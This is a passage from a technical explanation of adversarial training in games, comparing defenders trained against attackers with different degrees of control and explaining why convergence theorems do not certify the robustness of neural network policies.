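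In each column, the best defender is the one trained against the same degree of control. Training against too weak an attacker hurts the defender more than training against too strong an attacker. Against an attacker with full control, the defender trained for 30% control gives up 0.21 more than the one trained for full control. Against an attacker with 30% control, the defender trained for full control gives up only 0.06 more than the one trained for 30%. A developer who is unsure how much control an attacker will have should therefore prepare for more rather than less, at least in this game.

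### Why the proof does not certify a neural network

A large network uses the same parameters for every state instead of storing a separate probability for each, so an update that improves its play in one position can make it worse in another. The proof requires that some small change can improve any suboptimal defender by enough, but with shared parameters such a change may not exist. Training can then stop at a policy that no small step improves, even though a much more robust one exists.

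The number of updates required is another obstacle. The theorem bounds it by a polynomial in the number of states, which is too large to be useful in a game with as many positions as Go. The bound can be enormous even in small games. One term in the proof for the first version contains 1/(1−γ)⁷, which is 10^14 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of updates, offsetting that term alone would take about 10^28 updates. Real training may converge far sooner, as it did in Kuhn poker, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

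The theorem also applies to a training procedure and gives no exploitability figure for any particular network the procedure produces. The evidence that the sumo robots are robust is that new attackers scored lower against them, but those scores set only a lower bound on exploitability. Certifying a network would require a proven upper bound, like the one for Cepheus.
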